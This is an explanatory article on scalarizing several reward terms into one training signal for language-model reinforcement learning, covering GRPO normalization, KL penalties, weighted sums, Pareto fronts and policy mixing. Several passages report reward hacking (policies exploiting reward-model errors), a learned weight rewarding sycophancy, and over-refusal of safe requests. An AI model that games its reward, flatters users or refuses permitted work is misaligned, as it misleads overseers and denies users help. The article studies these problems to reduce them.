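# Combining several rewards into one training signal: weighted sums, normalization and constraints

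## Reward terms, advantages and the training update

Companies that build language models usually finish training them with reinforcement learning. The model generates responses to a set of prompts, a program or another model scores each response, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Early work mostly used a single score, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers now often use several scores at once, for correctness, adherence to a required format, length, helpfulness and harmfulness.

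But the update uses only one number per response. A rule that combines several scores into that number is called a *scalarization*, and the choice of rule affects which behaviour the training rewards. The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Other rules rescale the scores before or after adding them, or turn some of them into constraints, which are limits that must hold while the model is trained to maximize the rest.

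### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. A policy with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Classical reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of actions, each with its own consequences, but language-model training usually treats the whole response as one action and gives it one score (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Each kind of score is a *reward term*.

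A reward term takes the fewest resources to produce when it comes from a rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained models on competition mathematics with a rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used two rules to train a model that calls external software tools. One gives 0 or 1 depending on whether the response has the required structure, and the other gives between −3 and 3 depending on how well the tool names and parameters match a reference.

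No simple rule recognizes a tactful answer, so for qualities of that sort developers train a *reward model*. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training data are comparisons: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. If $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward model's score, it sets

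$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all the comparisons. Scores of 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one imply a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the order that people chose.

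The loss for a reward model trained on comparisons depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss the same, so a reward of 3 has no meaning until someone picks a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shifted the scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues both shifted and rescaled the scores, giving them mean 0 and variance 1. The scores are also noisy. In the InstructGPT work, labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people outside their training data about 70 percent of the time.

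A *judge model* is a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions together with the prompt and one or more responses, and returns a verdict or a grade. It needs no training comparisons of its own, and a developer can change the criteria by editing the instructions. Lambert notes that judges tend to be less accurate than purpose-trained reward models on tests of reward modelling.

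### From a score to an update

A score does not indicate which of a model's billions of parameters to change. Policy-gradient methods supply that link. For each sampled response they compute the direction in parameter space that would make the response more likely, then move along it by an amount that depends on how good the response was:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

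Here $J$ is the expected reward, and the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. $A$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the response scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero barely changes its probability.

Suppose every response to a prompt earns a reward between 8 and 10. Multiplying each response's gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, by its raw reward would push up the probability of every sampled response, poor ones almost as much as good ones. The preference for good responses would emerge only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes most of this noise, and it leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the response. This is because the probabilities of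 all responses sum to one, so the average gradient is zero and remains zero when multiplied by the baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm most early systems used, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each point in the response. This value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the response is scored only at the end.

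Zhihong Shao and colleagues gave both reasons in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for replacing the value network with something simpler, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in their experiments), scores them, and uses the group as its own yardstick. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, group mean $\mu$ and group standard deviation $s$, the advantage of response $i$ is

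$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), that leaves out the division:

$$A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = r_i - \mu.$$

(The group mean does depend slightly on the response it judges, since that response is in the group. This turns out to be harmless. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that leaving each response out of its own baseline multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantages by $G/(G-1)$ and changes nothing else.)

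*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, illustrates GRPO with four attempts at a mathematics question, scored 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The GRPO advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. Dr. GRPO's advantages are half as large. The table compares this group with three others.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
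|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, then −0.58 three times | +0.75, then −0.25 three times |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.9825 | 0.00433 | +1.73, then −0.58 three times | +0.0075, then −0.0025 three times |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | all 0, by convention | all 0 |

The second and third rows have the same GRPO advantages, although one has a correct answer and three wrong ones, and the responses in the other differ by only a hundredth of a point. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a group by ten leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged but makes the Dr. GRPO advantages ten times larger. With a single reward term, this is often convenient because the designer need not worry about scale. It matters far more when several reward terms share an update.

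The last row gives the model nothing to learn from, because every response scored the same. A third method, DAPO, discards such groups (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*).

Researchers still disagree about whether the division is a good idea, even for one reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, *SPPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a correct response in a large group as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that are correct. One success in 64 attempts therefore gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 0.98 under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because questions that are very hard or very easy for the model receive extra weight. Their experiments do not isolate the effect, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of the response. The main result they report, much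 shorter incorrect responses, is what their argument predicts from that second change.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size. Under simplifying assumptions, including that each question has exactly one correct response, the paper proves that the reward variance on a question bounds how sharply the objective curves there. When the variance is small, the objective curves less and a longer step is safe. In the paper's runs with models of 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation worked better than not dividing or dividing by a global figure. At 7 billion parameters, the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and on how much the prompts differ in difficulty, and neither formula is the obvious default.

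Papers on GRPO use two versions of the standard deviation. The *population* version is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean over all $G$ responses. The *sample* version divides the sum of squared distances by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes it larger and the advantages smaller. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the population version. The *GDPO* paper gives advantages of ±0.7071 for two responses with rewards 0 and 1, which matches the sample version; the population version would give ±1. For the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the sample version reduces the advantages from ±1 to ±0.87, but for a group of 64 the difference is under one percent. The examples here use the population version, except where they quote a paper that uses the sample version.

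### A second objective in single-reward training

A reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like the text it learned from. A policy under enough pressure will drift to responses that score well and read badly. To limit the drift, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a charge from the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to produce some response, the penalty for that response is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. This is called the *KL penalty* because the log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

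So training with "one reward" usually has two objectives already, a high score and closeness to the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to write positive text, letting it move further from its starting point raised the reward but made the writing less natural. In some runs they also raised and lowered $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a coefficient that adapts in this way as in effect a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on a constraint.

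Implementations differ in where they put the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward at each token. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, includes the penalty as a separate term in the training objective, with a coefficient of 0.04, so standardizing rewards within the group doesn't affect it. Some developers drop the penalty when the reward is a rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues did so, arguing that a rule that checks the final answer stays accurate however far the policy moves.

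### Why several scores must become one number

Suppose that, of two responses to a delicate medical question, response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, while response B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A scores 0.5 higher on helpfulness but 0.6 lower on harmlessness, so deciding which response training should make more likely requires an exchange rate between the two scores. If one point of harmlessness is worth $k$ points of helpfulness, A is better when $0.5 > 0.6k$, which means $k$ is below about 0.83, and B is better when $k$ is above that.

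The choice remains even if each score gets its own update, because the updates are then added, and for any one response both are multiples of the same vector, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If helpfulness has advantage $A_1$ and weight $w_1$, and harmlessness has advantage $A_2$ and weight $w_2$, the parameters move by $(w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where the term in parentheses is a single number.

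The trade-off between criteria used in training is not always the one its designers would defend. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria could conflict, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. They had labelers prioritize helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because they said these were what they really cared about.

Some comparisons need no exchange rate. For example, a third response, C, that scores 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness loses to B at any exchange rate that gives both qualities positive value, because B scores higher on both. In general, one option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every reward term and strictly better on at least one. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available option dominates it. Of these three responses, only A and B are Pareto-optimal.

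The same definition applies to policies, with average scores in place of the scores of single responses. The Pareto-optimal policies form the *Pareto front*, where a policy can improve on one reward term only by getting worse on another. Ziegler and colleagues plotted such a front for their positive-text task, showing the highest reward attainable at each distance from the reference model. A policy that falls short of the front can be improved on one of these two measures without getting worse on the other. If two policies are on the front, one with more reward and the other closer to the reference model, the choice between them again depends on the coefficient $\beta$.

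## The weighted sum: what the weights mean and which trade-offs they can reach

Most developers settle the exchange rate between reward terms before training, as a list of fixed weights. With reward terms $r_1, \dots, r_d$ and non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$, a response receives the total

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

This is *linear scalarization*, or the weighted sum. One extra point on $r_1$ adds $w_1$ to the total, the same as $w_1/w_2$ extra points on $r_2$, so the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their terms. In the medical example, the two responses tied at an exchange rate of about 0.83. Response A scores higher with weights of 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and response B scores higher if the second weight is raised to 0.9. Doubling both weights would change neither result, so researchers often scale the weights to sum to 1.

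### The units behind the weights

The ratio of two weights tells us little unless we also know the range of each reward. In the tool-calling task described earlier, correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. With equal weights, going from the worst tool call to the best adds six times as much to the total reward as going from a broken format to a valid one. This factor of six comes from the ranges, even if nobody intended it, and rescaling correctness to run from 0 to 1 would remove it without changing either weight.

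A designer can read the range of a rule off its code, but the Bradley-Terry scores of a learned reward model are unbounded, as Lambert notes. Each score is the logarithm of a positive "strength", so a lead of one point multiplies the odds of being preferred by $e$, about 2.72. The zero point is even more arbitrary than the earlier example of adding 100 suggested. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding a different constant for every prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. This does no harm to a weighted sum, because all the responses to a prompt shift by the same amount.

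The scale causes more trouble because a Bradley-Terry model fits the gap between two scores to how consistently people choose one response over the other. If labelers pick the safer response 90 percent of the time, the gap is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If they pick the more helpful response only 60 percent of the time, the gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. With equal weights, a typical difference in safety then counts more than five times as much as a typical difference in helpfulness. That ratio comes from how consistently the labelers agreed, which doesn't measure how much each quality matters.

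Training length also affects the scale of a reward model's scores. Once the model ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly, it can lower its loss further just by stretching its scores. Doubling the score gap in a correctly ranked pair from 1 to 2 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.13. So a reward model that trains for longer may end up with a larger scale, and more influence on a weighted sum, without having learned anything new about which response is better.

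Mapping every score onto the range from 0 to 1 solves the problem only partly, at best. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *STAGE* that sharing a numerical range does not make scores comparable in meaning or settle their relative influence. How much a term varies acts as a hidden weight, so a term whose scores all fall between 0.8 and 0.9 will have little influence. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, but finds that the model does not behave as intended.

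### Which points on the Pareto front a weighted sum can reach

A common objection to weighted sums is that they can miss part of the Pareto front whatever the weights. Consider three possible responses with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of the first two is always at least 0.5, so no weights make the third response the best.

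If a policy chooses at random between the first two responses, giving each half the time, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the third response on both terms. The third response is therefore Pareto-optimal only among policies that always give the same response.

The argument generalizes. If two policies have average rewards $v_1$ and $v_2$, following the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise gives average rewards of $p v_1 + (1-p) v_2$, so every point on the line segment between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is attainable. The set of attainable average rewards is therefore *convex*, meaning it has no dents. At any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set, there is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two rewards) that touches the set and leaves all of it on one side. The slope of that line gives weights under which the point is best.

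Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove a sharper version for problems with finitely many states and actions. In these problems the attainable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for some set of strictly positive weights. If policies must be deterministic, the weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal ones. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) already contains the same construction for stochastic policies, in which mixtures of policies that are optimal for linear weights cover the whole Pareto front. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) credits this construction to 2009 work by Vamplew and colleagues.

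Language models normally sample their responses, so they fall under the stochastic case and the simple form of the objection fails. It can still hold for a model that always outputs its most likely token, or for a network too small to represent the required mixture. Even a deterministic model can reach some intermediate trade-offs, because training averages the rewards over prompts and the model can give the first kind of response to half the prompts and the second kind to the rest.

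But many developers care about individual responses as well as the average. If (1, 0) is a full answer to a dangerous question and (0, 1) is a refusal, the mixture gives the dangerous answer half the time. A developer who wants every response to be acceptable on both rewards would prefer the third response, but no weighted sum will favour it.

There is also a problem of control. In the example, equal weights make the first two responses and all their mixtures tie, while any other weights put everything on one response. A developer who sweeps the weight from 0 to 1 sees the policy jump from one extreme to the other. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. Leaving out a small constant, the quantity is

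$$\max_i\; w_i\,(V_i^* - V_i),$$

where $V_i$ is the policy's average on term $i$ and $V_i^*$ the best average attainable on that term alone. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 now give the mixture with averages (2/3, 1/3), and other weights give other mixtures. If the policy must be deterministic, equal weights select the balanced response, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 against 0.5 for the others. The maximum makes the objective harder to optimize, and Qiu and colleagues had to reformulate it to get an efficient algorithm.

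### What the KL penalty changes

Adding the KL penalty removes these jumps. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

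$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Each set of weights therefore has exactly one best policy, even where the front is flat.

The table applies the formula to the three responses, assuming the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The entries are the rounded optimal probabilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

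| Weights | No penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | any mixture of the first two | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.29 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.29 |

The policy now shifts gradually as the weights change, but it keeps some probability on inferior choices. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the average rewards are about (0.48, 0.48), just short of the (0.5, 0.5) on the front. This policy is optimal only if staying close to the reference model is itself a goal.

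In the formula, a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in $Z$, which confirms that the zero point of a reward model does not matter here. The overall size of the weights does matter, because they enter only as $w_i/\beta$. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. A developer who adds a third reward term without reducing the other weights may therefore also let the model move further from its reference.

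### How developers choose the weights

The most obvious way to choose weights is to try several sets and keep the one that gives the best result. Wang and colleagues tested nine weights for helpfulness, from 0.1 to 0.9, and gave harmlessness the remainder. The best helpfulness weight was 0.5 when they sampled many responses from an unchanged model and kept the highest-scoring one, but 0.6 when they trained the model with PPO. Both procedures used the same two reward models, so a weight tuned for one procedure may not suit another.

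Each candidate set of weights may require a full training run. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of runs with an algorithm called PALM. It relies on the fact that a small change in the weights changes any given policy's weighted total only slightly, so a policy trained for one set of weights is nearly optimal for similar weights. PALM lays a grid over the possible weights and trains a new policy only where it cannot yet show that an existing one is good enough. It then discards redundant policies, leaving a small collection that contains a nearly optimal policy for every set of weights. A developer can compare how these policies behave instead of guessing at weights. However, the guaranteed upper limit on the collection's size still grows exponentially with the number of reward terms.

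Another approach is to standardize the units first. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, rewarded summaries for covering the topics of their source documents and for keeping to a target length. They estimated each term's standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on about 5 percent of the training set and then set

$$w_i = \frac{f_i/\sigma_i}{\sum_j f_j/\sigma_j},$$

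with an emphasis factor $f_i$ of 2 for topic and 1 for length. Suppose the standard deviations were 0.05 for topic and 0.2 for length. The weights would be 0.89 and 0.11, and a one-standard-deviation difference in topic would count exactly twice as much as one in length. That is easier to interpret than a raw weight, though the 2 is still a judgement, which Li and colleagues tuned on development data. An estimate from the start of training can also go out of date as the responses change.

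Sometimes a developer can't name an exchange rate but does know how particular responses should rank. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, worked backwards from such rankings at OpenAI. They began with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They also wrote short statements about a response, for instance that it contains an apology or that it judges the user, and had a language model estimate the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true. The total reward was

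$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score. For every prompt they generated four responses whose proper order followed from their written policy. If the model ought to refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed refusals and a response containing the forbidden material. They then fitted the weights to minimize a hinge loss, which for a response $a$ that should beat a response $b$ is

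$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once $a$ leads by one point, so a lead of 0.4 leaves a loss of 0.6. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the fit adapts the weights to the helpfulness model's scale. With only about 20 features for each type of response, the fit took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per category gave a low error rate.

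Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained on helpfulness data alone and with one also trained on human safety ratings. Members of the research team judged the responses without seeing which model wrote them.

| Training | Responses free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
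| With fitted rule weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |

These figures compare whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the benefit of fitting the weights. Runs with hand-set weights provide a closer test. Those weights fell in steps from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for forbidden content, and were used either unscaled or multiplied by ten. They generally led to more refusals of safe requests but could also make the model safer. Fitting seems to have moved the model to a different trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals, and it isn't clear that it improved both.

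Fitted weights also reproduce the faults of whoever supplied the rankings. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 scored criteria and used 89 of them. They fitted the weights to rankings made by the model they were about to train. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Because the weight belonged to a named criterion, the researchers could spot the error and replace the weight with a penalty. After that, the model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

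When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, the trained models became more helpful and more harmful. This was likely given their prompts, which they chose so that the more helpful response was also the less safe one. They also trained each model to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool, so it is unclear how well such weights work under reinforcement learning, where the model can search for responses that exploit the scoring.

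### Compressing high scores before adding

In a weighted sum, an outstanding score on one term can pay for a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues reduce this by transforming each score first. They choose a reference score $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ for a good-enough response to the prompt, then add

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference on property $i$. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. If judgements of the properties are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on all of them, so the sum behaves like a logical AND.

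One response might beat the reference 90 percent of the time on each of two properties, while another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Each response's raw scores relative to the references add up to 4.39, so the plain sum gives them equal rewards. The products of their win rates are 0.81 and 0.45, so with a KL coefficient of 1, the transformed reward favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

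This transformation can also select the response that no weights could reach. Multiply the scores in the three-response example by ten, giving (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and set both references to 5. The transformed totals are −5.01, −5.01 and −2.63, so the balanced response has the highest total. A mixture of the other two still averages −5.01, because the transformation applies to each response before averaging.

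Well below the reference, $\log\sigma$ is almost a straight line, so an improvement in the raw score raises the transformed score by nearly the same amount. Above the reference, the curve flattens towards zero. With raw scores and a KL coefficient of 1, moving from a 99 percent to a 99.9 percent chance of beating the reference makes a response about ten times as likely relative to its starting probability. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. This *saturation* is useful because a reward model can hardly distinguish two such good responses, and a policy that increases the difference in score may only be exploiting the reward model's errors. In runs with one reward at a time, training on raw scores filled the responses with lists or with advice to consult a professional, and the transformation substantially reduced both.

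Wang and colleagues then combined helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the transformed sum with the best of their nine weighted sums. The transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both properties. That measure suits the transformed sum, which was designed to reward success on both. Still, its advantage was largest when training had moved the model far from its starting point, where training on raw scores led to reward hacking.

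Applying $\log\sigma$ to scores that had not been centered on their reference points gave worse results than no transformation, because the arbitrary zero point then determines where saturation begins. Like the weights, the reference points affect the balance between rewards. Lowering a reference point makes its term saturate sooner, which shifts training toward the other terms.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

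In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue against combining rewards at all, on the grounds that differences in scale make reward weights an unreliable control and that forcing several preferences into one update produces a compromise that serves each of them poorly. Their system, PRISM, trains a "positive" policy for each reward term and a single "negative" policy for responses that fail on any of them. The policies share one language model and differ only in their learned prefixes. At each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' logits (the numbers from which a model computes token probabilities) and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's logits. A user can change these logit weights after training.

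The derivation of PRISM itself starts from a weighted sum of rewards with a KL penalty. Leave out the negative policy for simplicity, and let $\pi_k$ be the optimal policy for reward $r_k$ alone, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_k/\beta)$. If the weights sum to 1, then

$$\prod_k \pi_k(y)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted sum. At the optimum, mixing policies gives the same result as mixing rewards, with the same exchange rates and dependence on units. Any advantage of one over the other has to come from how training works in practice.

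The separation there is only partial. Every positive policy still updates the shared network, so their gradients can conflict. The training responses come from the combined policy, so the mixing weights also influence training. Adding logits one token at a time only approximates the equation above, which holds for whole responses.

Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on models of up to 3 billion parameters with at most three reward terms. On science questions, its overall score beat the strongest baseline by 17.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but by only 0.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger gain came mostly from formatting. On GPQA, the harder of the two benchmarks, the DeepSeek model followed the required format in 81 percent of its responses, compared with 28 percent for the best baseline, while correct answers rose only from 31 to 33 percent. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports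 a lead of 8.0 points, but it gives the GPQA average as 58.45 when the three components average 47.62. Correcting this error reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

In the tool-calling test, PRISM roughly matched GDPO on strict accuracy (36.2 against 36.4 percent) and was 1.3 points ahead on a more lenient measure. Liang and colleagues do not state which weights their summed-reward baseline used, so poor weights could explain some of the gap in format. For a developer who wants one fixed trade-off, these results give little reason to abandon weighted sums. The stronger reason to use PRISM is that the trade-off stays adjustable. In three settings that each gave one term a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25, correctness, format and length were each highest in the setting that gave them the most weight. With three reward terms, generating a response took 2.12 seconds instead of 2.01, although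 computation grows with every policy added.

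## How one reward term comes to dominate a sum

A reward term's *effective weight* is its actual influence on the update, which can differ from the weight the designer chose for two reasons. First, responses to the same prompt may vary far more on one term than on another, so the more variable term determines which responses rank highest. Second, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences when there are no large ones. Leaving out the division prevents this enlargement but doesn't correct unequal variance, so a developer needs to know which of the two is causing the mismatch.

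### Unequal variance within a group

What matters within a group is how widely a term's scores spread. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a term's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Let $R = \sum_j R_j$ be the total, where each $R_j$ already includes its weight. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ that of the total. The advantage is $A = (R-\mu)/\sigma$. Subtracting a constant leaves a covariance unchanged, and dividing by $\sigma$ divides it by $\sigma$, so

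$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{Cov}\Big(R_i, \sum_j R_j\Big) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma}, \qquad X_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j).$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}.$$

The theorem assumes a very large group. The same formula holds for a group of eight if it uses that group's own variances and covariances, which can differ a lot between groups.

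When the terms are independent, $X_i$ is zero and each term's correlation with the total is $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If two such terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.10$, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. If the scores are also normally distributed and we pick two responses at random, the one with the higher total scores higher on the term with the larger standard deviation 94 percent of the time, but on the term with the smaller one only 56 percent of the time.

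Dr. GRPO has the same correlations, because its advantage is GRPO's multiplied by $\sigma$, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation. All the responses in a group share one divisor, so dividing by it doesn't change the ratio between the terms' contributions. This fits Ichihara and colleagues' translation runs, where a more variable readability score crowded out accuracy under both methods.

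Negative covariance between the terms can make the update work against the narrow one. If the same two terms have a correlation of −0.5, then $X_i$ is −2.5, the total has a standard deviation of 4.58, and the correlations with the advantage become −0.33 for the narrow term and 0.98 for the other. The responses that the update makes more likely then tend to score worse on the narrow term. This happens whenever the correlation between the terms is below −1/5, the negative of the ratio of their standard deviations. A developer who adds a mild length penalty to a widely varying helpfulness score may therefore still get longer responses, if the helpful ones tend to be long.

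High variance in a reward term is a problem when it comes from arbitrary units or noise, but it can also reflect real differences between responses. If responses differ greatly in correctness and hardly at all in tone, most developers would want correctness to determine the ranking.

### Small terms in groups that otherwise agree

In an example group of four responses, each correct answer earns 1 point, and responses 1 and 3 earn a 0.1 bonus for brevity. The table gives the GRPO advantages when all four responses are correct and when only the first two are.

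| Response | Bonus | Total, all correct | Advantage | Total, only 1 and 2 correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | −1 | 0 | −1.09 |

When all four responses are correct, only the bonus varies, and it creates an advantage gap of 2 between responses that earn it and those that don't. In the mixed group, the gap between two equally correct responses is about 0.2. The bonus has a nominal weight of 0.1 in both groups, but its effective weight is ten times larger when all four are correct. Under Dr. GRPO, the gap would be 0.1 in both groups.

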